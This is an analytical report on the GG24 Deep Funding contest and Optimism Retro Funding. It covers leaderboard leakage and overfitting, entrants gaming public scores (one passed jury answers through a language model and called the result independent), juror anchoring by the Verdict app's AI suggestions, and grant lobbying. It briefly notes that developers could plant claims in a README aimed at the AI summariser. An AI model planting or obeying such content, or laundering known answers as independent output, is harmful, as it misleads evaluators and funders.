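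James led for several days with a score of 0.1637. His write-up describes a formula that starts from the seed weights and raises the weights of dependencies that are widely used or valued at Level I, using a few coefficients set by hand. It doesn't mention tuning the formula on the Level III leaderboard, so James may have earned his lead by ordinary modelling, though his score covered only three repositories.

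### The organisers release the answers

The contest was due to close on 19 May. Shortly before that, according to James, the organisers extended the deadline and published the hidden evaluation data. He complained that anyone who wanted a perfect score could now get one, and wondered how the organisers would choose the winners.

Other entrants soon proved him right. One, i-anasop, copied in the published weights and found that the error would not go below about 1.57 × 10⁻¹⁰, probably because of rounding in the file. Another, bobs, submitted three different models on 26 May. All three scored 0.0000 because, as bobs acknowledged, each file contained the 162 published weights and the models affected only the other 80 repositories.

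The release helped entrants who had not spent two months testing the leaderboard, because it gave them what the others had already learned about the hidden answers. It also gave Level III entrants their first current jury weights to train on. But it came after people had worked for weeks towards a different goal, and it made the public ranking useless for the final week. bobs noted that the rules had changed as well as the deadline, and that the best strategy had gone from submitting early and often to submitting files that differed from one another.

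Entrants expected the final ranking to use jury data they had not seen. Omniacs.DAO, Ash and bobs all wrote before that ranking came out, so their positions on the public leaderboard don't show who won the prizes. The Level III prizes were $2,500, $1,500 and $1,000.

### From 0.27 to 0.0753

Ash's history shows how little the public score reflected the quality of a model. For about a month, Ash adjusted an existing file that scored around 0.27. More than 50 submissions, using many different methods, failed to improve it. Three attempts to start again from general principles scored between 0.91 and 1.06. At least one put the dependencies in a reasonable order but got the sizes of the weights badly wrong.

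Once the answers were out, Ash built a new model with 22 features. It counted how many source files in a project used each dependency and combined this with ratings from language models. The counts corrected some obvious mistakes in the ratings. For example, the language models had rated chai, a testing library, as unimportant to Hardhat, but 161 of Hardhat's files used it. The new model scored 0.3600, worse than the old file, but Ash trusted it more because it applied the same method to every repository.

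To test the model, Ash fitted it to two of the three repositories and predicted the third. The total error rose only from 1.0889 to 1.1274. This is encouraging, but it somewhat overstates the model's accuracy. Ash could see the answers for all three repositories while improving the features, so each held-out repository had already influenced the design.

A later version scored 0.0753. For the three public repositories, Ash asked a language model to write the weights directly, with a prompt that explained which dependencies mattered and why. The prompt for Prysm contained the jury's weights. It listed three dependencies as equally important, at about 0.20 each, and another at about 0.0002. One model gave the top three 0.154 each. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them 0.20 each, and Ash chose it for that repository.

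The prompt contained the weights, so it is hard to accept Ash's claim that the language model "independently produced" them from the reasoning there. The reasoning about Prysm may be sound, but Ash worked it out after seeing where the earlier model disagreed with the jury, and then picked the language model that followed the suggested weights most closely. An earlier experiment, which Ash called a diagnostic and "Not a model", used values near the known answers directly and scored 0.0526. On the public repositories, the 0.0753 version differs from that experiment mainly in passing the answers through a language model before they reach the file.

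For the other 80 repositories, Ash's final entry combined weights from the feature model (75%) with weights from prompts that were written by a program and contained no jury answers (25%). This blend might carry over to unseen data, but it had no effect on the public score.

### Why scores leak, and how to limit it

An entrant who submits one file and looks at the score usually learns very little about the hidden answers. But if the entrant uses each score to decide what to change in the next file, some changes will raise the score because they fit the jury's real preferences, and others because they happen to fit the noise in a small sample. After many rounds, the entrant has kept many changes that fit only the noise, so the public score no longer estimates how the file would do on new cases.

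Blum and Hardt (2015) analysed this problem in *The Ladder*. In the simplest attack they considered, an entrant submits random answers and combines the ones that score slightly better than chance. The unearned gain grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of submissions to hidden answers. For the same number of submissions, the gain would be about 30 times as large in a contest with 16 hidden answers as in one with 16,000.

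Allowing fewer submissions per account would have made Ash's month of adjustments and Omniacs.DAO's dozens of files slower or impossible. But it would not stop entrants from opening extra accounts, as a reviewer reported that Omniacs.DAO had done in 2025, or from learning from one another's scored files. Both duemelin and bobs analysed collections of earlier submissions.

Organisers can also round the scores. With rounding to two decimal places, Omniacs.DAO would have seen 0.33 throughout its long series of adjustments to the language and security libraries. It could still have seen that blanks helped, because the score would have dropped from 0.36 to 0.33. Entrants can also respond to rounding by making bigger changes, as the chatbots did at Level III when small ones stopped affecting the score.

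The Ladder rule, proposed by Blum and Hardt, updates an entrant's displayed score only when a new file beats the previous best by more than a set margin. Otherwise the entrant sees the old score again. With a margin of 0.01, an entrant who had already scored 0.29 at Level II and then submitted zeros would learn only that the result was no better. The jury's average of 0.77 would stay hidden unless the entrant opened a new account. The rule would not have prevented the 29 blanks, because they produced a large improvement.

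*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman, Hardt and colleagues, 2015) proposes a different method, which compares a model's performance on the training data with its performance on the hidden data. If the two are close, the entrant sees only the training result. If they differ by more than a threshold, the entrant sees the hidden result with random noise added. The hidden data stays useful for many more submissions, because most of them reveal almost nothing about it. But the method needs training data of the same kind as the hidden data, which Level III entrants lacked until the release. With three repositories, the noise needed to hide the answers would also have hidden most real differences between models.

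The Ladder has the same difficulty with small samples. Its guaranteed accuracy improves only with the cube root of the number of hidden answers, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful for 16 answers, let alone three repositories.

Evidence suggests this matters less in practice than in theory. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar, Recht and colleagues, 2019) compared public and final scores in more than 100 contests on Kaggle, the best-known platform of this kind. It found little sign of serious overfitting, even though entrants had submitted many times. But those contests usually had far more hidden data than GG24, and some of the contests that did show overfitting had small test sets. The study also predates chatbots that can suggest and write dozens of files for an entrant to try.

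*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models based on people's votes between pairs of answers. It reports that a few large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best, and that Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good models each receive a score with some random error, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations too high, even if nobody adjusts a model in response to the scores. The paper recommends limiting private testing and banning the withdrawal of poor results. In a funding contest, a public record of every submission would let reviewers see whether a winner had succeeded by trying many submissions, but it would also give rivals more scores to learn from.

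### What would carry over to the other 80 repositories

A final test on repositories never used in public scores helps more than any of these measures. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI competitions offer the best standard for evaluating generative AI, similarly favors tests in which no example is too similar to one in the training data, because people expect these systems to handle new inputs. The usual method, by contrast, splits similar examples at random between training and testing.

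Several Level III entrants ran a small version of such a test after the release by fitting a model to two of the public repositories and predicting the third. The table shows the average error per repository on the leaderboard's scale, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst.

| Entry | Public score | Error on a repository left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Seed weights, unchanged | about 0.35 | about 0.35 (no training) |
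| Ash's feature model | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Unsigned entry using boosted decision trees | 0.0175 | 0.63 |
| bobs's tree model, with the answers copied in | 0.0000 | 1.34 |

Among the three trained models, those with better public scores did worse on an unfamiliar repository. Three repositories are too few to rank the methods, and a model trained on only two of them is at a disadvantage. Even so, the unsigned entry shows how easily an entrant could miss the problem. Its builder thought the public score of 0.0175 agreed with a held-out error of 0.0151, but the held-out figure is the error per dependency, and a repository has dozens. The errors add up to 0.63, about 36 times the public score.

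The unchanged seed weights did at least as well on unfamiliar repositories as any of the trained models. They had an advantage because the jury app showed jurors the same weights before they judged. Most entrants also seem to have relied on a common starting point. When bobs compared earlier submissions on the dependencies that did not count towards the public score, the typical correlation between two files was about 0.99, so competing entrants were submitting almost the same weights for the 80 repositories outside the public sample.

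## The Verdict jury app: predicting jurors who start from an AI's suggestion

Jurors in GG24 saw the seed weights in Verdict, a web app that shows them an AI's opinion before asking for theirs. Its designer writes in the post *Lessons from Building Verdict* that he built it between October and December 2025, after studying about 650 comparisons by 45 jurors from the trial. He is almost certainly Allan Niemerg, the 2025 entrant who built an AI persona for each juror, because someone replying to the post thanks "Allan" and the app's AI is called Nalla-1, which is Allan backwards.

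### What the trial jurors did

Jurors in the trial gave a median multiplier of 5. When the designer fitted a single set of weights to all the comparisons, the median ratio between projects was 1.8. He concluded that jurors exaggerated differences about threefold because the app gave them no idea of a reasonable multiplier.

The jurors also disagreed about which project was better 40% of the time, which could explain most of the gap even if no juror exaggerated. That rate implies that a typical pair of projects splits the jury about 72 to 28. If every juror says "5 times", but 28% say it in favour of the other project, averaging the logarithms gives a ratio of about 2.1. So the jurors may have held strong, opposing opinions that the fit averaged into a mild preference.

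Either way, an entrant can match the jurors' scale without knowing anything about the projects. Raising every weight to the same power, then rescaling the total to 1, stretches or shrinks all the ratios together. An entrant can tune the power to fit the jurors' answers. The power has a large effect on payments, because two projects sharing a sum would split it 64 to 36 at a ratio of 1.8, and 83 to 17 at a ratio of 5.

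The size of a multiplier also seems to depend on how long a juror thinks. In *deepfunding jury analysis*, when two jurors judged the same pair of dependencies, the one who took longer typically gave a smaller multiplier but rarely picked a different winner. The times are rough because they come from the gaps between votes. A model that predicts hasty jurors' multipliers well may be predicting the effect of their haste.

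Entrants can also learn to predict disagreement about the order if it reflects stable differences between jurors. If some jurors favour the programs that run the network and others favour developer tools, an entrant can do well by estimating how many jurors are in each group, without knowing which group is right.

One juror rated Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a browser-based editor for writing smart contracts. The designer says this judgment, combined with the rest of the data, gave Solidity about 25% of all funding. The formula and the choice of data must also have mattered, because duemelin's fit to the trial comparisons gave Solidity 10.5%. A juror who types the largest three-digit number probably means "vastly more". A model can predict that answer just by learning that this juror likes extreme numbers.

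The juror could not see how the answer affected the payments. An app could show the shares that each answer implies, which would help with extreme multipliers without suggesting a winner. One proposal in Gasquez's notes is to ask jurors only which project is better, because they use different scales when they say how much better. Verdict kept the multipliers and gave jurors an AI's multiplier to compare with their own.

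### One ranking behind several kinds of help

A Verdict juror starts by picking the three most valuable repositories from a list of 98, which the app sorts by estimated value. The app then adds seven at random, and the juror can swap any of these seven for another random one. One juror said that repositories near the top of the list got disproportionate attention. The designer intended this, because he wanted the most data on the projects that would receive the most money. But choosing three favourites implies 285 comparisons, because each favourite is judged more valuable than the other 95 repositories. If the organisers use these comparisons, the order of the list could influence many of them at once.

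The juror then compares repositories in pairs, with an AI-written summary of each. GPT-4o-mini wrote each summary from the project's README (an introductory page by its developers) and a research report from another OpenAI model. The designer also gave it the project's rank in a set of weights by David Gasquez and four sample summaries for projects at different ranks. The weights use Elo, a chess rating method in which beating a strong opponent raises a player's score more than beating a weak one.

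Without the rank, the model wrote promotional boilerplate that made every project sound important. The rank probably also makes the summaries harder for projects to manipulate. Developers control their README and could fill it with claims meant for the AI that describes their project to the jury, but they would gain less when the prompt ties the summary's tone to an outside ranking. But a juror who reads the summary to form an independent opinion is already being shown a version of the ranking through its tone.

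Verdict also displays Nalla-1's recommended winner and multiplier, with a short explanation. For each pair, the designer calculated a comparison from the Elo weights, put it in the prompt as an anchor, and instructed the model to depart from it less than 10% of the time. The model therefore usually justifies a conclusion it was already given. A juror learns little from finding that the recommendation agrees with the two summaries, because all three come from the same ranking.

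The designer wanted jurors to have one informed view that they could accept or argue with, because few people know 98 repositories well. Jurors praised the summaries more than any other feature, and one called them "the BEST part of the app". Several who might have skipped an unfamiliar pair answered after reading the summaries. The post gives no figure for how often jurors accepted the recommendations, so the effect of the recommendations at Level I is unknown.

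The designer also invited model builders to supply recommendations, though none had done so when he wrote. A builder who accepted would advise the jury and then compete on how closely the jury followed that advice. Gasquez was already close to that position, because his Elo weights shaped what jurors saw and he entered Level I with weights that drew partly on a panel of AI agents, as he explains in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*. There is no sign that he sought this advantage, and his weights were public, so his rivals could use them too.

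At least one person, duemelin, seems to have tried this. duemelin lists an "ELO Exploit" that scored 0.4269 among failed approaches, and explains that the Elo figures from phase 2 did not match the "ground truth" from phase 1. If phase 1 means the trial, its jurors voted before Verdict existed, so the failure is not evidence that later jurors ignored the AI.

### Dependency tables with the answers filled in

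For dependencies, Verdict uses the AI's seed weights as the default. A project's maintainer (a developer responsible for it) sees the project's dependencies and their weights in a single table, and changes any weights that look wrong. Jurors in the trial had instead compared dependencies in pairs, from lists so full of minor build tools that the task seemed absurd.

To produce the seed weights, an AI agent first searched each project's code and reported how it used each dependency. A language model then compared random pairs of dependencies, about five pairs for every dependency in the table. It had to argue for each side before choosing a winner and a multiplier. The prompt's criteria were how much of the project relied on the dependency, what would break without it, how hard it would be to replace, how much work it had saved, and how much of the job it did itself. A Huber fit turned the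 results into weights. A project with 70 dependencies needed about 350 comparisons, more than the 240 the organisers planned to collect from people across all projects.

Several maintainers said the AI had correctly identified the three to five most important dependencies. They typically corrected perhaps four to seven entries in a table of up to 70. One maintainer argued for giving much more weight to the dependencies the AI had ranked second and fourth, because of their role in upcoming Ethereum protocol work that was missing from the AI's information. A human jury should add this kind of information, and maintainers have more time to provide it when they spend less time on trivial entries.

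The published jury weights look like AI suggestions that people partly edited. In duemelin's figures in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, the four largest weights for Prysm are exactly 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10, and the five largest for Hardhat are also round numbers. Based on bobs's percentages, about 49 of the 162 weights are below 0.0001, which is less than $1 out of $10,000. A maintainer is unlikely to have typed dozens of such numbers, so most of them probably came from the AI. The largest weights for checkpointz, 0.5892, 0.2545 and 0.1242, are not round, perhaps because nobody edited them or because the app rescaled them after an edit.

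The seed weights scored about 0.346, which means the jury moved about 17% of the credit and left the rest where the AI had put it. The AI may have been right about most of that. Maintainers may also have accepted weights they would never have chosen themselves. The published data isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

### Predicting the edits

One entrant, i-anasop, reasoned that most jurors probably edited only a few values, so he treated the seed weights as the strongest available evidence. He then added other public signals, which reduced the error on the three published projects by 12%. The most useful signal was whether the same developers had contributed to both a project and its dependency.

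The unsigned entry with boosted decision trees went further by predicting only the difference between the jury's weight and the seed weight, then adding the seed weight back. A dependency's rank within its project by seed weight accounted for 60% of the measured importance of the model's inputs, and two other inputs based on the seed weights brought the total to 77%. So the model predicted even the jurors' corrections to the AI mostly from the AI's own ranking, and its builder acknowledged that it was "essentially a rank-calibrator".

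Suppose a maintainer would give a dependency 10% if asked without help, the table shows 4%, and the maintainer settles halfway, at 7%. An entrant who copies the table misses by 3 points, and so does one who correctly works out the maintainer's own opinion. If the maintainer moves more than halfway towards the table, copying it gives the smaller error. In the notation of Yeung and colleagues, the app's influence has become part of the juror bias b, and unlike most biases it is available as a file that anyone can download.

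Other entrants tried to work out the jurors' rules. One Level I entry checked an earlier version against the trial jury for systematic errors, then multiplied its estimates by a factor for each category, such as 3.0 for a primary programming language, 2.5 for a program that executes transactions and 1.8 for a library. At Level III, Ash gave less weight to dependencies from the project's own organisation, dependencies with commercial backing, and tools used only during setup.

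Three projects provide very little evidence for these principles, though they may be reasonable. A funder might decide, for example, that a project shouldn't receive money twice through its own libraries. Ash treated a shared organisation as a reason for less weight, while one of bobs's models added weight when the owners were the same. Ash attributed the jury's low weight for blst, a cryptography library, to its venture-capital backing, but the jury gave 20% of Prysm's credit to gnark-crypto, which also comes from a company, Consensys. Ash had earlier suggested that blst's weight was low because a different library already covered the same function.

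bobs saw the clearest rule in a zero. Hardhat depends on Microsoft's TypeScript, but the jury weight was zero, and bobs concluded that jurors did not think Microsoft needed the money. However, TypeScript does not appear in the published jury file at all. James counted only 3,517 pairs in the seed file, fewer than the contest required, so some required pairs were missing from it. If TypeScript was one of them, the maintainers may never have seen it in their table. What bobs read as the jury's opinion of large companies could be a gap in the data.

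### A persona for each juror

Niemerg's personas took the idea of predicting jurors furthest. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, the reviewer who called them gaming also said that Niemerg could have had the best model if the method worked perfectly. Another reviewer put the entry in the top five because it seemed much more likely to generalise than a model trained on a few jury answers and repository statistics. Unlike a model fitted directly to jury answers, a persona can judge a project that no juror has seen. The first reviewer did not call Gasquez's panel of nine models gaming, and another reviewer praised it as a committee mimicking jurors.

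Gasquez asked his models which project had contributed more to Ethereum, while Niemerg used personas to predict what a particular juror would say. If that juror leaves or changes their mind, Gasquez's question still applies, but the persona keeps predicting a judgment that nobody holds.

The organisers' description supports Niemerg. *Distilled Human Judgment*, a call for entries to the pilot, promises power only to models that accurately predict the operators' decisions. An entrant who takes that literally and imitates each juror has followed the instructions. It is also hard to define which imitation to forbid, because a juror's answers reflect both expertise and habit. A preference for technical specifications, for example, might be a bias or the reason the organisers invited that juror.

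But the organisers recruited experts to judge software, and a model can imitate their habits without learning anything about software. A useful test of a pattern is whether it would still help to predict a new group of experts using a different app. The jurors' views on double payment might help, but a preference for the number 5 or for whatever the AI recommended would not. It would also be useful to show jurors the patterns in their answers and ask whether they endorse them, since some would probably reject a multiplier of 999. By this standard, using the persona method to capture a juror's reasons is legitimate, but using it to capture their quirks is gaming. Entrants have no reason to separate the two while both improve their scores.

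While building Verdict, its designer tried to simulate the ten most active GG24 jurors and found the results "lackluster". The simulated jurors tended to pick the first option when the options were in alphabetical order, and they gave round multipliers such as 5 whatever the underlying weights implied. The real jurors' median answer in the trial was also 5. The designer gave up on the simulation and anchored the AI to the Elo weights instead.

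Researchers have had similar trouble with legal juries. Harrington and Stillwell, in *Michael Scott is Not a Juror*, gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 the demographic profiles of real mock jurors and asked for each person's ratings. The AI ratings consistently differed from the human ones. Demographics are weaker evidence than a juror's past answers, so this doesn't rule out better results for Deep Funding. *Silicon Reviewers*, which proposes simulating the expert panels that award research grants, cites 85% accuracy for AI models of individual behaviour. It proposes checking the simulations against real decisions, then using them to test new funding rules cheaply before applying the rules to real applicants. Deep Funding's organisers could use simulated jurors similarly, for example to test how easily an entrant could exploit a scoring rule.

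### How far people follow the suggestions

No one has published an experiment on Verdict's jurors, but two experiments on similar tasks give reasons for concern. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 people produced over 7,000 labels for text where more than one answer was reasonable. Some worked alone, and others saw a language model's suggestions in one of three forms. People who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident. They adopted the suggestions often enough to change the overall distribution of labels significantly.

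The researchers then used the assisted labels to grade language models, and the models' measured performance rose significantly. It rose because the people providing the correct answers had moved towards the models' answers, not because the models had improved. An entrant who submits weights close to the seed weights benefits in the same way.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman, Kern and colleagues (2025) tested what makes people catch an AI's mistakes. They randomly varied the quality of the first three suggestions, whether participants had to correct the errors they flagged, and whether accuracy earned money. Among the 2,784 participants, those who had to make corrections engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favoured it. Verdict's dependency table also requires extra work only from jurors who change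 an entry.

Verdict's maintainers know their own software far better than typical study participants know their task, and many of them probably care more about the result, so they may be better at resisting bad suggestions. Jurors at Level I are more like the study participants, because they often judge projects they barely know. The AI's help is also most useful on those pairs, and simply removing it would take that help away.

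### Getting the jurors' own opinions back

The simplest remedy is to have jurors pick a winner and a multiplier before they see Nalla-1's answer, then let them revise. The app would record both judgments. The organisers could score entrants on the first and use the second for payments if they believe the AI improves it. The app could keep the summaries, but without the Elo rank in the prompt they would need another protection against self-promotion.

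Maintainers can't reasonably fill in 70 weights from scratch, and a similar task failed in the trial. But they could name their five most important dependencies and give each a rough share before the table opens. They usually correct only four to seven entries, so this might capture most of what they have to add.

Another approach is to withhold the suggestions at random. Comparing judgments with and without them would measure the AI's influence directly, and the unassisted judgments could serve as a fairer test of the entrants. The small number of comparisons makes this difficult. Suppose jurors agree with Nalla-1 60% of the time when they can't see its answer and 75% of the time when they can. With 200 comparisons, half of them unassisted, that difference would be 2.3 times its standard error, just large enough to detect. If only a fifth were unassisted, the difference would be 1.8 times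 its standard error and could easily be due to chance. Several answers from the same juror also provide less information than the same number from different people, so the real test would be weaker than these figures suggest.

Scoring entrants only on the jurors' changes doesn't affect the ranking if each change is simply the weight minus the seed weight. The same seed weight is subtracted from the entrant's prediction and the jury's weight, so every error stays the same. For example, suppose the seed weight is 4%, the jury's is 10% and the entrant predicts 9%. The entrant's weight is wrong by 1 percentage point. The predicted change is 5 points and the actual change is 6, so the change is also wrong by 1 point.

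The organisers could instead score only the weights that jurors edited, so that entrants earn no credit for the untouched ones. But entrants would then know that every scored weight had changed, and could predict large changes everywhere without any penalty for the many weights that jurors had checked and accepted. The app would also need to distinguish weights that a maintainer had checked from those that nobody had read.

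It would be better to pay prizes only for improvement over the seed weights on projects outside the public sample. Under this rule, the builders of the three trained models that entrants tested on unfamiliar projects in 2026 would have earned nothing. That would be harsh if the jurors had started from those same weights. The rule therefore works best with unassisted judgments, where a model that evaluates projects better than the app's AI has a fair chance of beating the seed weights.

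## Optimism Retro Funding: lobbying the people who vote on grants

Applicants can also influence evaluators directly, by asking for their support or by being their friends. Optimism, a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and records the results there, is an example where the sums are large and everyone knows who votes. Its Retro Funding programme, earlier called RetroPGF, pays projects for completed work in the network's own token, OP. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) puts the total for the first four rounds at over $100 million.

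Round 3, held in late 2023, was the largest of these. It divided 30 million OP, worth about $90 million when Optimism distributed it, according to Gitcoin. About 145 voters, whom Optimism calls badgeholders, had 643 applicants to consider.

### Voters who invited one another

The Optimism Foundation explained how it chose voters for round 3 in *RetroPGF 3: Voting badge distribution*. The 69 people who had voted in round 2 could vote again, and each could invite one more person. The 50 largest recipients of round 2 money could also invite one person each. The Foundation added ten voters, who could each invite one more.

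Not everyone who was invited voted. The Foundation's results list 146 voters, of whom 76 were new. Earlier voters had picked 42 of the newcomers, and projects funded in the past had picked 24. (The published groups add up to 77, so one figure is slightly off.) About one voter in six had therefore been chosen by a project that might well apply for money again.

The Foundation noticed that voters tended to pass badges to teammates. For round 3 it barred them from inviting anyone they worked with on their main project, meaning one that took over 25% of their working hours or provided over 25% of their pay. They could still invite friends and former colleagues. One forum commenter later called the voters "basically a nepotocracy".

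At least one voter thought that being invited to vote could create an obligation to the inviter. In the thread *Badgeholder Conflict of Interest Disclosures*, joanbp (2023) promised not to vote for the applicant Kernel, having received the badge through Kernel. The written rule covered income, so it did not clearly require this promise.

The public voting data is anonymous, so nobody outside the Foundation can tell how many other voters favoured the projects that had invited them. The Foundation could check, because it could inspect the ballots and had publicly recorded who invited whom, but it does not seem to have published such a comparison.

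### The value of the seventeenth vote

Voters chose which applications to judge and proposed an amount for each, up to 5 million OP. According to Optimism's voter manual, the awards depended on the median of these amounts. A project received nothing unless at least 17 people voted on it.

This quorum could make one vote very valuable. The median recipient got about 45,000 OP, or $135,000 at Gitcoin's valuation. A project with 16 votes for about that amount would get nothing, but one more vote, even from someone only mildly impressed, would get it about $135,000.

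Cuesta Cañada (2024), in *RetroPGF 3: Learnings & Reflections*, the organisers' retrospective, reports that applicants contacted voters "en masse" because they feared missing the quorum. A small poll, which he calls unrepresentative, found that each voter had received more than 15 direct messages. If that was typical, applicants sent over 2,000 messages in all. He also acknowledges that some participants saw the round as a popularity contest.

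Once a project was sure of the 17 votes it needed, more publicity could hurt it, because a lukewarm supporter would lower its median. A well-known project therefore did best by approaching only people who already loved it. *Opening the RetroPGF ballot box* (Carl Cervone, 2024) gives the example of Modular Crypto, which had 50 votes, 31 of them small, and a low median. Aestus Relay had only 22 votes but a high median.

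Voters also had little time to check what applicants told them. The 133 voters cast 21,813 votes, about 164 each, though Cervone puts the average at over 200. The median voter spent 16 hours on the round, including meetings and workshops, or about six minutes per project.

To reduce voters' work, Optimism let them publish lists of suggested awards for others to copy, so one friendly voter could influence several ballots. Voters could include their own projects, and Optimism only recommended that they disclose the conflict. Cuesta Cañada reports a handful of cases in which people abused lists to promote their own applications. Most of the 20 most-used lists included no clear reason for the amounts.

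### What the evidence says about friendship

Participants made stronger claims in the *RetroPGF Round 3 Feedback Thread*. Cooper, whose two music projects received 72,000 OP, wrote that teams without experience in governance and lobbying were at a disadvantage, partly because they had no existing relationships with voters. Subli, another recipient, complained that only some projects got the chance to pitch live on Discord. Griff, who took part in the voting, wrote that people in such a small community naturally want to vote for their friends. These firsthand accounts are plausible, but none includes a measurement.

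Cervone's finding that better-known projects had higher median votes is the closest thing to a measured link. But he counts a project as well known if it received at least 36 votes, so he is comparing two voting results. A useful project would probably attract both more votes and larger ones. His data contain nothing about friendships, and he deliberately did not look for collusion.

Optimism had switched from the mean to the median after round 2, which limited how much one voter could raise a friend's award. Suppose each of the 133 voters allocates the full 30 million OP on their ballot, and one gives a friend's project the 5 million maximum. Under the mean, that vote would add about 38,000 OP, or $113,000, to the project's award. Under the median, it has no more effect than any other vote above the middle.

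Briman and colleagues find that none of the voting rules in the first four rounds was strategyproof, so a voter could sometimes get a result they preferred by voting insincerely. They recommend a "moving phantoms" rule, which adds artificial votes before taking each median so that the awards fit the budget and honesty is always the best strategy. This wouldn't stop an applicant from befriending a voter, however, because a voter who sincerely wants a friend to be paid can favour that friend while voting honestly.

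### One suspended voter

Optimism already had rules against favouritism. An early manual, OP Labs' *RetroDAO Badge holder instructions*, told voters not to promise votes and to avoid private negotiations with possible recipients. By round 3, the code of conduct also said voters should not vote for organisations they expected any money from.

The Foundation reports in *RetroPGF 3: Conflicts of Interest & Season 5 Citizens* that it examined 55 randomly chosen ballots after the round and found no violations. If six of the 133 voters had broken the rules in a way the reviewers could see, a sample of that size would have missed all six only about 4% of the time. Widespread open self-dealing is therefore unlikely. The check provides much weaker evidence about undisclosed interests, and none about friendships that involve no money.

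The Foundation suspended one voter, lightclient, for round 4. He belonged to Protocol Guild, a group of Ethereum developers who share their donations, and he voted for the guild after several warnings. He received 0.88% of the guild's income, so the largest effect of a single vote in Cervone's analysis, 35,000 OP, would have brought him about 300 OP, or $900. Voters could allocate at most 5 million OP to any project, so he could not have given the guild his entire 30 million OP allocation, as one commenter claimed.

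Another guild member argued that the punishment would teach voters to hide their interests, since lightclient had been open about his. The Foundation replied that he had ignored a clear rule. It's hard to see what else it could have done after the warnings, but the objection is reasonable in general, because most conflicts are harder to spot than membership of a public guild. Optimism later paid 100 OP to each voter who had disclosed their conflicts, according to *Retro Citizen Rewards*.

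By round 5, under the policy in *Retro Funding 5: Self-Dealing Policy*, the voting app automatically removed a project from a voter's ballot once that voter disclosed a conflict of interest. The Foundation published the disclosures. Voters logged 19 conflicts, compared with 2,926 project votes, but an undisclosed friendship would still have gone unnoticed.

### Voting on metrics, then on projects again

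The round 3 retrospective attributed much of the trouble to subjective judgments about too many projects, and quoted a participant who wanted rewards to move from "vibes-driven to data-driven". In round 4, voters therefore chose among impact metrics, such as the number of new users a project brought in or the transaction fees it generated. Open Source Observer, a group that analyses open-source funding, reports that 108 voters weighted 16 metrics, which were then used to divide 10 million OP among 230 projects.

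Under this system, an applicant gains less from befriending a voter, because a vote for any metric also helps every other project that scores well on it. The applicant has more reason to raise its own score. Before round 3, Cooper had already urged teams to focus on measures such as transactions and trading volume, because he thought voters would reward them. The incentive to raise these measures may have produced useful work, but it also encourages fake activity.

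Optimism returned to votes on projects in round 5, but made lobbying harder. Cervone explains in *Opening up the ballot box (RF5 edition)* that the organisers randomly assigned each of 111 voters to one of three categories, with 20 to 30 projects in each. Voters were expected to rate every project in their category except those with which they had a conflict, so applicants no longer needed to find 17 people willing to look at their application. If an applicant wrote to all the voters, about two-thirds of the messages would go to people who were not rating the project.

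Eighty percent of voters gave something to every project in their category, which favoured applicants who divided their work into several applications. Upnode received 285,000 OP for three applications, after getting 62,000 in round 3. Cervone considers splitting work this way a predictable response to such even awards. Some small projects that had not split their work also gained.

Round 6 kept the random categories. In 2025 Optimism moved to algorithmic evaluation, so applicants have more to gain from influencing the formula or its data than from befriending the people who judge projects. Open Source Observer's analyses of rounds 4 and 5 describe how people voted, so they can't show whether private lobbying fell or whether applicants inflated their metrics.

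### One friendly juror among 5 and among 50

In his visual guide to Deep Funding, which Gitcoin published in March 2026, Kevin Owocki promises funding "without lobbying or popularity contests". He argues that large groups of evaluators encourage public campaigns and small groups encourage private lobbying. Deep Funding's random sampling is supposed to avoid both.

For example, suppose honest jurors would all give a library $5,000, but one friendly juror says it deserves five times as much. The payment is proportional to the jury's estimate, which averages the logarithms of the jurors' answers, and the library is small enough that its gain barely changes the total. With n jurors, including the friendly one, that juror's answer multiplies the payment by 5^(1/n).

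| Who judges the library | Average gain from one friendly juror |
|---|---|
| The same 5 people, known in advance | $1,900 |
| All 50 jurors | $160 |
| About 5 of the 50, drawn at random | $190 |

In the last case, the friend has a 90% chance of not judging the library. Random sampling therefore gives the organisers roughly the protection of a 50-person jury for a tenth of the work. It also discourages lobbying, because the applicant must win over people who will probably never see the project.

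The gain depends on how extreme an answer the friend is willing to give. A friend who answers "999 times" instead of "five times" would raise the payment by about $14,900 on a jury of five and by $740 on a jury of 50. A fitting method that limits outliers would reduce both gains.

In Deep Funding, a juror's favouritism towards a friend also has to influence the models before it can affect funding. A model fitted directly to the jury's comparisons would copy much of the favouritism, while one that relied on other information might copy little. For the thousands of dependencies that no juror examines, an applicant would have to influence the models instead.

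### Deep Funding's jurors are few and easy to find

The GG24 jury was closer in size to the small panel than the large one. *Lessons from Building Verdict* reports that after three months there had been about 50 logins, and roughly 20 people had completed the whole process. If all 20 judged the library in the example, a friend's fivefold answer would be worth about $420.

Verdict's public launch, which Buterin shared online, produced few jurors. Devansh Mehta, who ran the programme, got most of the data by personally messaging people he or others already knew, so someone who knows the organisers' circle could guess many of the jurors' names. He also sat with maintainers, in person or on calls, while they filled in their dependency tables. His presence probably improved their answers and may have discouraged blatant favouritism.

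Anyone with a name registered on the Ethereum Name Service, which gives Ethereum accounts readable names, could join the jury too. Five supporters of one project would have made up a fifth of a 25-person jury. The designer expected the names to help filter out spam, but that would not exclude real supporters with established names.

Jurors could also avoid much of the random selection by naming a friend's project as one of their three favourites.

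At the dependency level, the maintainer is often the only juror, so if they give a library five times as much credit, it gets five times as much from that project. A library's developers can easily find the maintainer through the project's public code history. They may already know each other, because developers often contribute to the libraries they use. The overlap in developers that helped i-anasop predict the dependency weights could reflect such ties, but it could also reflect the libraries' real importance.

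Deep Funding's organisers have reported no case of anyone lobbying a juror. That is only mildly reassuring, because they have not published a check like the Optimism Foundation's review of 55 ballots. The sums at stake have also been much smaller than Optimism's, so applicants have had less reason to lobby.

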